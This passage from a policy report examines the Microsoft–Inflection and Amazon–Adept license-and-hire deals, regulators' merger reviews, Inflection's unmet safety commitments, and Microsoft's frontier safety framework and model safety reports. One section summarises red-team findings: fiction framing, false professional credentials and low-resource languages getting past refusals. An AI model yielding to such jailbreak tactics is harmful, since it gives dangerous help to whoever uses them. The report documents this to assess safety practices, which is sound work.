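The European Commission (2024) took a broader view than the CMA of what had moved. It considered that the deal involved all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft. It noted that Inflection had announced a shift to a different business, its AI studio, and classed the agreements as a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger.

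Microsoft's deal with Inflection fell below the EU's thresholds, and nobody had notified it in any member state. The Commission therefore invited member states to refer the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets them ask the Commission to examine smaller deals. Seven sent requests. On 3 September 2024, before the Commission had accepted any of them, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina/GRAIL case that a member state cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explained that the deal did not meet its national thresholds and that it did not yet have the power to examine deals below them.

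Microsoft later notified the Commission of the deal under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest online platforms to report planned concentrations involving digital services. Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval* points out that this was paradoxical, because Microsoft's notice made clear that it did not regard the deal as a concentration.

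Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, came closest to calling the deal a purchase. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (November 2024) describes a "de facto takeover of Inflection by Microsoft". After examining Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, the office found that the deal was worth more than €400 million, which is consistent with the press reports and met the value threshold in German law. But the law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users, so the office closed the case.

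All three authorities thus rejected Microsoft's view that it had only hired people and licensed technology. Only the CMA went on to assess the deal's effect on competition.

### Policy on license-and-hire deals since then

Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* notes that before the German decision, the Bundeskartellamt had not considered itself able to use merger control against direct hiring. Its new position would still not cover a startup with a promising product but few German customers. LexBlog describes a proposal to close this gap by letting the office also consider a target's "possible or future" activities in Germany.

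Elsewhere in the EU, some authorities can "call in" deals that fall below the usual thresholds. In late 2024, Bird & Bird listed eight countries with such powers (Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden) and four more that were considering them, including France and the Netherlands. A country that can review a deal itself can also refer it to the Commission, so call-in powers can overcome the obstacle that ended the EU's review of Inflection.

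British policy was moving toward restraint by the spring of 2025. The law firm Weil counted five CMA inquiries into AI partnerships, and only in Microsoft/Inflection did the regulator find that it had jurisdiction. In March 2025 the government announced a consultation on making the merger rules more predictable, including the share-of-supply test. Weil expected the CMA to keep treating mass hiring as a possible merger, because the proposed reforms did not focus on the definition of an enterprise. But the CMA had jurisdiction over the Inflection deal only through the share-of-supply test. If a reform prevented it from counting market shares so flexibly, a similar deal could escape review even if the CMA still regarded the staff as an enterprise.

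Hu and Varghese reported at the time of the deal that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already making inquiries about Microsoft's AI investment. In January 2026, the FTC announced a wider examination of license-and-hire deals but gave no single test for which ones count as reportable acquisitions. An American company planning such a deal therefore still has to judge from the facts of its own case whether the deal is reportable.

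## Inflection's record on its commitments since the deal

Sean White took over as chief executive of Inflection on 19 March 2024, the day Microsoft announced that it had hired his predecessor. White is a computer scientist who had led research and development at Mozilla. Hoffman, the only founder who stayed, recruited him, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). The company still had Pi, its models and its 2023 commitments, but almost everyone who had worked on them had left.

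### The company under new management

White first planned to sell to businesses. On the day of the deal, Inflection said it would build and fine-tune custom models for commercial customers. It would also host Inflection-2.5 on Azure and soon on other companies' clouds, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders*.

On 20 May, White (2024) introduced three executives in *Redefining the Future of AI*: Vibhu Mittal, a former Google scientist, as chief technology officer; Ted Shelton, from the consulting firm Bain, as chief operating officer; and Ian McCarthy as chief product officer. The post does not give any of them a role in safety, and it does not mention a safety team or any commitment to a government. White wrote that many more people would join within weeks. VentureBeat reported that about 70 people, roughly the whole staff, had left for Microsoft. According to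 an online summary of Business Insider's *Inflection AI has a new game plan* (2024), the new team had 12 people that week.

In August 2024 Inflection put usage caps on Pi. In October it launched the Inflection 3.0 family of models and a product called Inflection for Enterprise. It also gave access to developers who had been waiting since March to build on its models. Shelton's pitch was that companies should own their AI and adapt it to their own data and internal policies, according to Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*. By the following spring White was focusing more on practical business uses and less on pursuing superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). In August 2025 Inflection AI's home page still described a plan to rework Pi's conversational skills for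 large companies.

Inflection turned back toward consumers in July 2026 with a research and testing program called Inflection AI Labs (Inflection AI, 2026). Its first experiment is Pi Journeys, a chatbot that takes the user's contacts and relationships into account and is meant for people who are becoming parents, caring for a relative, changing careers or growing old. Pi also gained a better memory and voice, plus tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping. All of this runs on "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. The announcement does not identify the models Inflection started from, so it is unclear whether the company still trains any from scratch.

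By August 2026 Inflection had roughly 60 employees, slightly fewer than before the deal. Observer reports that the company had not raised new funding and that Hoffman was still on the board. The investors from before the deal had kept their shares. Inflection is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That purpose is to use AI to improve "human well-being and productivity".

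Inflection AI is still the company that the White House named in 2023, although its managers and most of its staff are new. In an October 2024 press release, it described itself as "refounded" under White, but in the same passage it dated its founding to 2022 and took credit for Pi. In the 2026 announcement, White says that "we pioneered personal intelligence" three years earlier, before he had joined. Since the company still claims its founders' achievements, it can't easily disown the commitments they made.

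### The Seoul commitments

Two months after the deal, Inflection made new promises to governments by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These came out of an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after White introduced his executives. Wang and colleagues list Inflection among the 16 original signatories, along with the six other companies that had made the White House commitments in July 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organizations had signed by February 2025.

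The Seoul commitments are more definite than the White House ones. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses its models for severe risks, at what thresholds it would consider those risks intolerable, and how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Inflection's October 2023 policy would not have sufficed as a framework, because it set no capability level at which the company would pause.

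The best record of who kept this promise is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A copy from December 2025, ten months after the deadline, lists Inflection as one of six signatories without a framework. The others were 01.AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Twelve companies had published a framework. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, only Inflection had not published a framework.

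METR's list appears to be reliable. An earlier version included Nvidia among the companies without a framework and marked xAI's framework as a draft. METR had updated both entries by December 2025, so it was evidently following new publications, and a framework it couldn't find would hardly count as public. Inflection may have published a framework in 2026, though its July announcement does not mention one.

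Every signatory to the Seoul commitments undertook to publish a framework, and Inflection could have done so with a short document explaining at what point its models would need testing for severe risks. METR has drafted a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which it offers as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Inflection's possible defense is that the Seoul text concerns frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that sells fine-tuned chatbots might conclude that it had nothing to write a framework about. But it would be odd for Inflection to argue that commitments about frontier models didn't concern it, because White had claimed the day before they came out that its model was among the five most competent language models in the world.

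The Microsoft deal is not much of an excuse for missing the deadline either. White's team accepted the Seoul commitments after the old staff had left, when it knew how few people it had. The new management was therefore responsible for this promise from the start, whoever was responsible for those of 2023. Losing staff may have made the framework harder to write, but Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which had not been through a similar deal, also missed the deadline.

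### What Inflection's score rests on

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is still the study by Wang and colleagues, in which Inflection earned 11 of 30 points based on documents released by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers accepted only material that the companies had deliberately released, not leaks or press reports. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, did the work without publishing anything, or published too little to earn the point.

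Inflection tied with Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, and only Apple scored lower. Among the seven July 2023 signatories, Inflection came last, 30 percentage points behind Amazon and Meta. It was also the only one of the seven outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members share information about risks, so it missed the points the others earned for membership. Inflection belonged to the Partnership on AI, another industry body, but the researchers gave no credit for that because they saw no sign that its members exchanged private information.

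It is tempting to blame the low score on the loss of staff, but the study has no score from before March 2024 to compare it with. None of the four companies that tied with Inflection had made a license-and-hire deal by then. The score may even make the new company look better than it was, because much of the evidence is older than the deal. The researchers looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, and their appendix cites a source for each point:

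| Points earned | Evidence | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forum for sharing information | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | 2024 |
| Bug bounty | Closed pilot described in the October policy | 2023 |
| Watermarking (four points) | None needed, as the flagship models produced no audio or images | None |
| Report on capabilities | Developer documentation for Pi 3.0 | After the deal |
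| Report on limitations | October policy | 2023 |
| Report on inappropriate uses | Terms of service | 2023 |
| Empowered safety team | October policy | 2023 |
| Protection of children | Work with Thorn, cited to the October policy and a Thorn publication | 2023 and 2024 |

Only the point for reporting capabilities is clearly based on work done under White, though the documentation for it consisted of sample prompts and responses. Without the four default points and the four based entirely on documents from 2023, Inflection would have three points.

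Inflection's point for its safety team is the most misleading. To earn it, a company had to identify a safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority to address risks. Inflection's October 2023 policy earned the point, so the company scored higher on this item than OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But by the end of 2024, most of the people described in that policy had probably been working for Microsoft for nine months. White may have hired a new safety team by then, but the appendix cites nothing about one.

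The study's final version appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI ethics. It gives Inflection the same total and safety-team point as the earlier, longer version, although some other companies' totals differ between the two. Microsoft has 73.3% in the published text and 83.3% in the longer version's text, though that version's chart shows 73%. This discrepancy doesn't change Inflection's position.

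Ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, shared Inflection's score of zero for protecting model weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may have security reasons for disclosing little about its security. The score therefore does not show that Inflection guarded its weights badly, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether the protections were still in place after the people who ran them left. Protecting the weights had also become harder, because Microsoft had probably received a copy and Inflection planned to run Inflection-2.5 on several clouds.

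### Whether Inflection still considered itself bound

In July 2024, a year after the White House announcement, MIT Technology Review's Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out each commitment. All but Inflection answered, according to Wang and colleagues. They write that the survey found companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but that it found less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report faults, and public reports on models.

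The other six companies replied, but Inflection's new management missed this easy opportunity to say whether it accepted the old promises. The commitments do not oblige a company to answer journalists, and a small team in its fourth month of rebuilding may have had more urgent things to do.

Some of those six also had weak records. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written for the same anniversary, draws on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. He found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models and that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments,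 partly because the wording was loose, and that even a bounty that left out many problems with models arguably complied. By that standard, Inflection's closed pilot would also have complied, at least while it was running.

No administration appears to have withdrawn the White House commitments, and they did not need renewing, so silence from Inflection would not have ended them. White's May 2024 post and the July 2026 announcement neither renew nor reject them, and his interview with Observer does not mention them. Inflection's decision to sign in Seoul suggests that the new management was willing to take on similar obligations, but it did not reaffirm what Suleyman had agreed to.

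### Breach or missing evidence

If Inflection promised to publish a document, its absence is good evidence that the company broke the promise. This applies to the Seoul framework and to the safety documentation that Inflection promised with each new model in its October 2023 policy. A missing document is weaker evidence about promises to test models or guard weights, which Inflection may have kept without telling anyone.

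Inflection 3.0 was the first new family of models under White. Wang and colleagues found a description of what Pi 3.0 could do but no safety test results, so Inflection probably failed to follow its own policy. However, it had promised only "applicable" documentation, and it may have given safety information privately to business customers. It could also have withdrawn the policy, as companies are free to do, but the researchers were still citing it as evidence of Inflection's practices at the end of 2024.

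Whether the White House commitments also cover the new models depends on the meaning of "current industry frontier", which is unresolved. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, Inflection 3.0 needed to be only modestly better than Inflection-2.5 to pass it, because Inflection-2.5 was already close to GPT-4 by the company's own figures. The models behind the 2026 version of Pi would almost certainly be covered, since by then even models that anyone could download and fine-tune were stronger than the original GPT-4. All five model-specific pledges would then apply, so Inflection would have to red-team the new Pi, including its use of tools such as shopping, and publish a report on its limits and safety tests. The July 2026 announcement contains no test results or reference to a report.

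If the frontier moves with the industry, the model-specific White House pledges do not apply to Inflection. White claimed only a top-five model in May 2024, and the company has since specialized in conversation and business software rather than in building the most powerful model. Inflection may also now fine-tune other developers' models, and the July text does not specify whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model or which company should test it. The available evidence does not prove that Inflection has broken these pledges, and on one plausible reading it has not.

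The three pledges without a scope limit are hard to break. Joining a forum was probably enough to satisfy the information-sharing pledge. The pledge on society's great problems commits companies to supporting research, training for students and workers, and public understanding of AI, but doesn't specify how much. A small donation or a free course might have been enough, and Inflection could have provided either without the researchers noticing.

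On societal risks, Inflection's own promise to study how personal AI affects people was more specific, but the first report from Inflection AI Labs, in July 2026, is market research. According to Inflection AI, it found that people who use AI rely on roughly two tools a day and three a week, and that they want AI to act as a coach, suggest recipes or pick music. The published findings do not address whether users become dependent on a chatbot or withdraw from other people.

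White seems to have thought about the second danger. He told Observer that he was not interested in building a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend, and that Inflection's systems should consider the other people in a user's life and help the user stay in touch with them. That is a sensible aim for a product meant for new parents and people caring for aging relatives, who may be lonely or under strain. Only a study of users could show whether Pi achieves it. The additional research and technical papers that Inflection AI Labs has promised would be an obvious place to publish one.

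## Which of Inflection's promises Microsoft's own commitments cover

Microsoft and Inflection made the same eight White House commitments on the same day. Almost all of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024. On one reading, the public lost nothing, because the people who had been testing Inflection's models would now test Microsoft's under the same commitments.

Microsoft's signature could cover only the new work that former Inflection staff did at Microsoft, because each signatory made the commitments for its own models. It did not cover Pi, which stayed with Inflection. The White House text left out much of what Inflection had promised in October 2023, such as a safety team that could stop a launch and research on how personal AI affects people. Whether those promises carried over to Microsoft depends on its other commitments and on how it has applied them to the models that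 Suleyman's division builds.

### Microsoft's promises on its own account

Microsoft announced extra pledges on 21 July 2023, alongside the White House commitments. It promised to apply the AI risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, across the company, and to support a national registry of high-risk AI systems. The registry was a policy proposal and did not bind Microsoft to test anything. The NIST pledge did affect Microsoft's conduct, and the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* still organizes its work under NIST's four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). The report also describes a central process that checks before each release whether staff have dealt with the risks.

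Microsoft and Inflection both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but only Microsoft published the required safety framework in February 2025, the month it was due. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks on nine features, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. Microsoft's is one of six that have all nine.

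### How the framework works

The current version is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), dated February 2026. It tracks five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research; escape from human control; and manipulation of people on a large scale. A model goes through up to four steps:

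1. Microsoft screens it with general benchmarks of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this during pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), after pre-training, after the later stages of training, and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months.
2. If the model shows "frontier capabilities", testers assess the dangerous capabilities directly. They try to bring out the most the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and rate each risk low, medium, high or critical.
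3. Microsoft adds safeguards to any model with a high or critical rating until the risk falls to medium or low. If it can't achieve this, it pauses development and deployment.
4. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the model.

A "high" rating for biological weapons means that the model would meaningfully help someone with a general scientific education make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to the list in 2026, but has not yet set thresholds for either and is still researching how to test for them.

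Microsoft's framework requires it to screen any model covered by the frontier-model rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It must also screen any model it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. These criteria are more precise than the White House's phrase "current industry frontier", but they make the framework's scope depend partly on legislation, so fewer models would need screening if lawmakers raised a threshold.

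The trigger for the second step is vaguer. The framework sets no benchmark score for a frontier capability, so Microsoft has to judge what counts as one.

The fine-tuning rule also applies to other companies' models, which could include those Microsoft licensed from Inflection. Inflection-2 took about 10²⁵ calculations to train, so the rule would apply only if Microsoft used more than 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to fine-tune it. A lightly adapted copy would instead fall under Microsoft's general AI program, which covers every model the company develops or deploys but is less specific about severe risks.

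### The former Inflection team's new work

Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman has led since March 2024, started with Copilot and then moved into building models. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft's New AI Models Add More Naturalistic Speech to Copilot*, reports that it released the first two in August 2025. MAI-Voice-1 generated speech for Copilot. MAI-1-preview was a language model that Microsoft released for public testing on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers for quality rather than safety.

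In June 2026 the division announced seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026) lists seven more models from November of that year, for cybersecurity, programming, images, speech and medical transcription.

Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in October 2026, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Ali Farhadi leads its Superintelligence team, which builds the company's most advanced models. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi's long-term aim is self-sufficiency for Microsoft, which has until now relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

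The CMA found in 2024 that the Inflection team was continuing at least its consumer AI work inside Microsoft. Two years later, much of the division's output was for programmers and large companies. The promises Inflection wrote for an empathetic companion suit this work less well, but its promises about testing, securing and documenting powerful models suit it better than they suited Pi.

### Safety documents for the in-house models

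Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) contains the kind of safety results that Inflection promised but apparently never published. During the model's development, red-teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios over 15 rounds, and each scenario had five to ten turns of conversation. The same few tricks kept working, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction or claiming to be a qualified professional. After Microsoft trained the model on such failures, the success rate of attacks fell by roughly 22% across the main problem areas.

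Outside firms and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is separate from Suleyman's developers, ran a second round of tests. They found that the model would provide material in Yoruba, Burmese and other less common languages that it reliably refused to provide in English. Microsoft AI added training data in these languages and closed much of the gap, but acknowledges it still has work to do.

The report also omits structured tests of dangerous capabilities, which Microsoft AI put "out of scope for this release". Microsoft AI did check whether the model refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model compared well with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But a refusal test does not measure how much help the model could give to someone who got past the refusal. In Microsoft's own tests, the most adaptive kind of attack got past the model's safeguards about 27% of the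 time. Anthropic's models did about as badly, so this weakness is not particular to Microsoft, but it makes the missing tests more important.

Microsoft may not have had to screen MAI-Thinking-1 under its framework. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter (one the model uses for any one piece of text) for each token of training data. The base model has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and California's threshold is ten times higher. The later reinforcement learning added an unknown amount of computation, but it would have needed to add more than 40% to reach even the EU threshold.

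Sources also disagree about how advanced the model was. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) says it matches Claude Opus 4.6 on a demanding software engineering test. Based on the published benchmarks, The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) puts it roughly on par with DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model. Neither the red-teaming chapter nor the model card gives a risk rating under the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft screened the model and found nothing alarming or thought the framework didn't cover it.

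Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* adds little on safety. It refers readers to the technical report for test results, and in the June 2026 version the entries for an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the training data read "The provider has not supplied this information."

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities, has a much better card. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes four kinds of testing by the AI Red Team:

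- benchmarks of skills such as writing malware and developing exploits, in an environment cut off from the internet;
- automated attacks that drew on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations;
- attempts by security experts to draw out the model's capabilities;
- realistic exercises with people involved throughout.

An outside assessor then found no critical problems. On ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can write working exploits, the model scored zero in all three categories. Microsoft also limits access to customers it has approved.

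This card doesn't give a framework rating either. The model has only five billion active parameters, so it is almost certainly too small to reach the legal thresholds, but Microsoft trained it for work close to one of the five capabilities the framework tracks. Size is a poor guide to how dangerous a specialized model is. Microsoft evidently recognized this, because it tested the model far more thoroughly than the framework appears to have required.

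Microsoft AI also published model cards for two image models from the summer of 2026, the *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) and the *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026).

MAI-Base-2 will be a better test of the framework. Microsoft announced in October 2026 that it had finished pre-training the model, which has 80 billion active parameters (凤凰网, *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, 2026). If Microsoft used as much data as it did for the previous base model's main training run, training MAI-Base-2 took about 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the European threshold. In that case, Microsoft should already have screened the model twice, during and after pre-training. If the model shows frontier capabilities, the framework also requires Microsoft to publish a risk classification when it releases the finished model.

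### Whether the White House commitments apply to these models

The July 2023 wording leaves Microsoft in much the same position as Inflection. If the "current industry frontier" means the best models of July 2023, MAI-Thinking-1 is well past it and falls under the first pledge, which required red-teaming that covered biological, chemical and radiological risks. Microsoft's refusal tests partly meet this requirement, but without capability tests they probably don't go far enough.

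If the frontier moves with the industry, most of Microsoft's in-house models have probably never been in scope. РБК-Україна's *Microsoft кидає виклик GPT і Claude* reports that, by Microsoft's own figures, MAI Code 2 performs 98% as well as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Suleyman claimed that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but he was comparing unfinished models on internal tests, and newer competitors were already on sale.

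Image models could be an exception, since the July text sets a separate benchmark for them, DALL-E 2. РБК-Україна also reports Microsoft's claim that MAI Image 2.7 leads a ranking of image-editing models. If it is also the best at generating images, the commitments would cover it on either reading, and Microsoft would be committed to publishing a report and providing a watermark or similar means of identifying the model's output.

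### The promises compared

The first column of the table comes from Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023). The last column covers only the team's new work at Microsoft, because none of Microsoft's rules apply to how Inflection runs Pi.

| Inflection's promise | Microsoft's nearest equivalent | Public evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team independent of product staff can stop a launch | Executives or their delegates approve frontier models; a central process checks all releases | The written rules | Replaced by something more formal but less clearly independent |
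| A model that fails internal safety standards can't launch | Internal safety benchmarks and the central check | Scores for MAI-Thinking-1 in eight categories of harm | Carried over, with better evidence |
| Outside specialists, including mental health professionals, red-team the models | Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms, with mental health among their subjects | Findings for MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Replaced by something stronger |
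| Testing for biosecurity risks, expanding to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones | Risk thresholds in the framework | Refusal tests, but no capability tests, for MAI-Thinking-1 | Stronger for models under the framework, doubtful for others |
| Safety checks at each increase in scale | Repeated screening and a duty to pause | The written rules | Stronger for models under the framework |
| Round-the-clock monitoring, with safety staff on call | Monitoring and incident response "as appropriate" | Extra monitoring of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Replaced by a weaker promise |
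| Restricted access to data and code | Encrypted weights, access limits and simulated thefts for high-risk models | The written rules | Replaced by something stronger |
| Lawyers and the chief executive review all training data | In-house processing of public and licensed data | Public data summaries for some models | Replaced; more open to outside checks |
| Safety documentation with each new model | Model cards and technical reports | Cards for at least four models from mid-2026 | Replaced by something stronger, though uneven |
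| A technical safety paper | Safety chapters in a technical report | The MAI-Thinking-1 report | Fulfilled for a different company's model |
| A bug bounty open to the public | A paid bounty for AI products, and a security center that takes reports | The bounty, open since October 2023 | Carried over |
| Research on the effects of personal AI | Manipulation as a tracked risk, without thresholds | Red-teaming on mental health | Lapsed as a promise |

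The first row is the hardest to judge. Microsoft executives, who receive a written case that the safeguards are adequate, make the final decision on a frontier model. Internal auditors and a board oversee the process, and staff can report concerns anonymously. But the framework does not require the executives or their delegates to be independent of the product business. The only people it describes as independent of a model's developers are the experts who decide when to bring in outside testers.

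Much depends on the power Inflection's safety team would have had in practice. A few people at a 70-person start-up whose chief executive wanted to launch might have had less power than they had on paper. There is no public example of the team stopping a launch.

Inflection promised round-the-clock monitoring, but Microsoft promises only to monitor, respond to and remedy problems "as appropriate". Microsoft runs a global cloud service and almost certainly has people watching it at night, so the weaker wording may not mean a weaker practice. However, the wording would make it harder to show that Microsoft had broken its promise.

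Microsoft has also made weights available in a way that Inflection's policy didn't address. Business customers can license MAI weights, fine-tune them on confidential data and run them within a closed part of Azure, according to РБК-Україна. Keeping the weights on Microsoft's cloud limits the risk of theft. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and Microsoft's tests before release would not catch changes a customer made later.

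Microsoft has published summaries of the training data for some models. AIAL's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), an outside assessment of one of these summaries, gave the general information section full marks for consistency and correctness but 46% for clarity.

Inflection's promise to research personal AI is the one that Microsoft's commitments most clearly leave out. Microsoft's framework treats manipulation as a danger to national security or public safety, which would not cover a lonely user who gradually stops seeing friends. Its red-teaming of mental health conversations is closer, but this looks for bad answers within a conversation rather than changes in a person's life over months. The research is still relevant after the team's move to Microsoft, since Copilot is also a consumer chatbot and now has a synthetic voice.

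### Microsoft's likely defense

Microsoft could reasonably argue that its company-wide rules exceed anything a start-up had promised. It has a dedicated red team, a published framework with a duty to pause, and a security operation that Inflection could not have afforded. It scored twice as high as Inflection in the study by Wang and colleagues, and it has published more about the safety of MAI-Thinking-1 than Inflection did about all its models combined. From the perspective of a user of Microsoft's products, the former Inflection team probably works under better safety rules than before.

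The defense is weaker at explaining what happened to Inflection's commitments. Microsoft had made its White House commitments before the deal, and they would have applied even if it had hired no one from Inflection. The later framework came from the Seoul commitments, which Microsoft made in its own name. Improvements in Microsoft's rules therefore did nothing for people still using Pi when its developers left.

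In December 2026 Suleyman called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, but he was speaking about the industry's most powerful models. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published that September, requires models to accept human intervention and shutdown. Inflection's October 2023 policy contains no such rule, so the draft is stronger on this point, but it covers only Microsoft's own models.

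In 2024, Microsoft argued to the CMA that it had only hired individuals and that Inflection still controlled its own business. This argument is the best indication of how Microsoft would respond to a claim that it had inherited Inflection's promises. By that argument, the promises stayed with Inflection too. Microsoft could still say that its rules are better than Inflection's were, but it could not easily claim to have been keeping the promises on Inflection's behalf.

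## Adept, Covariant and Amazon

Amazon made two license-and-hire deals in the summer of 2024, with the agent developer Adept in June and the robotics company Covariant in August. Amazon had signed the White House commitments a year earlier, on the same day as Microsoft and Inflection, but neither Adept nor Covariant ever signed them. Amazon's deals may therefore have brought more AI work under the commitments, whereas Inflection's staff had moved from one signatory to another.

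### The Adept deal

David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, co-founded Adept in 2022. Two of his first partners, the Google researchers Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani, later left to start another company. Adept built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in other software, such as extracting information from documents or processing applications. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024), Adept raised over $400 million and released some open-source models, but failed to launch a successful commercial product.

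Amazon confirmed on 28 June 2024 that it had hired Luan and four other co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). The four were Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) team, told his staff in a memo that "a few other deeply talented team members" were coming too. The full memo is in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*.

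Amazon hired more than "a few" of Adept's employees. An Amazon spokesperson told The Verge that the company had hired close to 66% of Adept's staff, and Amazon told GeekWire that about 20 people would stay at Adept. These figures suggest that Adept had about 60 employees and that about 40 moved to Amazon. LinkedIn showed around 100, so either some profiles were out of date or other people had left separately.

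Amazon also obtained a non-exclusive license to Adept's agent technology, a few of its datasets and its family of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Prasad expected the license to speed up Amazon's work on agents. He put Luan in charge of a new "AGI Autonomy" team and gave him an existing Amazon group that automated workflows.

The companies did not disclose a price. Citing people briefed on the deal, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would roughly recoup their $414 million. If Amazon provided all of that money, the deal cost it about $440 million before pay packages. It cost Amazon less if Adept refunded investors partly from its own unspent cash. The founders arranged the refund with Amazon's money, and Luan oversaw it. Investors had valued Adept at $1 billion the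 year before, so getting their money back was a poor result for them.

Amazon said the deal wasn't an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. Albergotti finds this plausible. He thinks Amazon wanted only the people, and paid the investors because the founders might want to raise money again and didn't want to leave their backers with a loss. But Amazon also licensed the models and some of the data, and Luan later wrote that his team at Amazon had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept". That statement would count against Amazon under the economic continuity test the CMA applied to Inflection, because it describes the same people continuing the same work.

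Adept might not have kept this team for long in any case. It had reportedly discussed possible deals with Meta and Microsoft in the preceding months. Adept said in its announcement that continuing to build both general intelligence and a product would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. According to Mobile World Live's *Amazon draws FTC scrutiny over hiring of Adept AI staff*, Amazon says Adept had decided to change direction before Amazon became involved.

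The remaining company planned to sell businesses agents built on its existing models. Zach Brock, its head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten remained head of product. With $25 million and about 20 people, Adept could afford to maintain a product for a while, but not to train large new models.

### The FTC's questions

In July 2024 the FTC asked Amazon for more details of the Adept deal. Reuters described this as an informal inquiry, which need not lead to an investigation, and Albergotti confirmed that the agency had sent a list of questions. Three senators had complained about the deal to the FTC and the Justice Department on 11 July, five days before Reuters published its story. Two of them, Warren and Wyden, have since said their letter prompted the inquiry. The timing is consistent with this, but the FTC was already investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection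 and could have turned to Adept without the letter.

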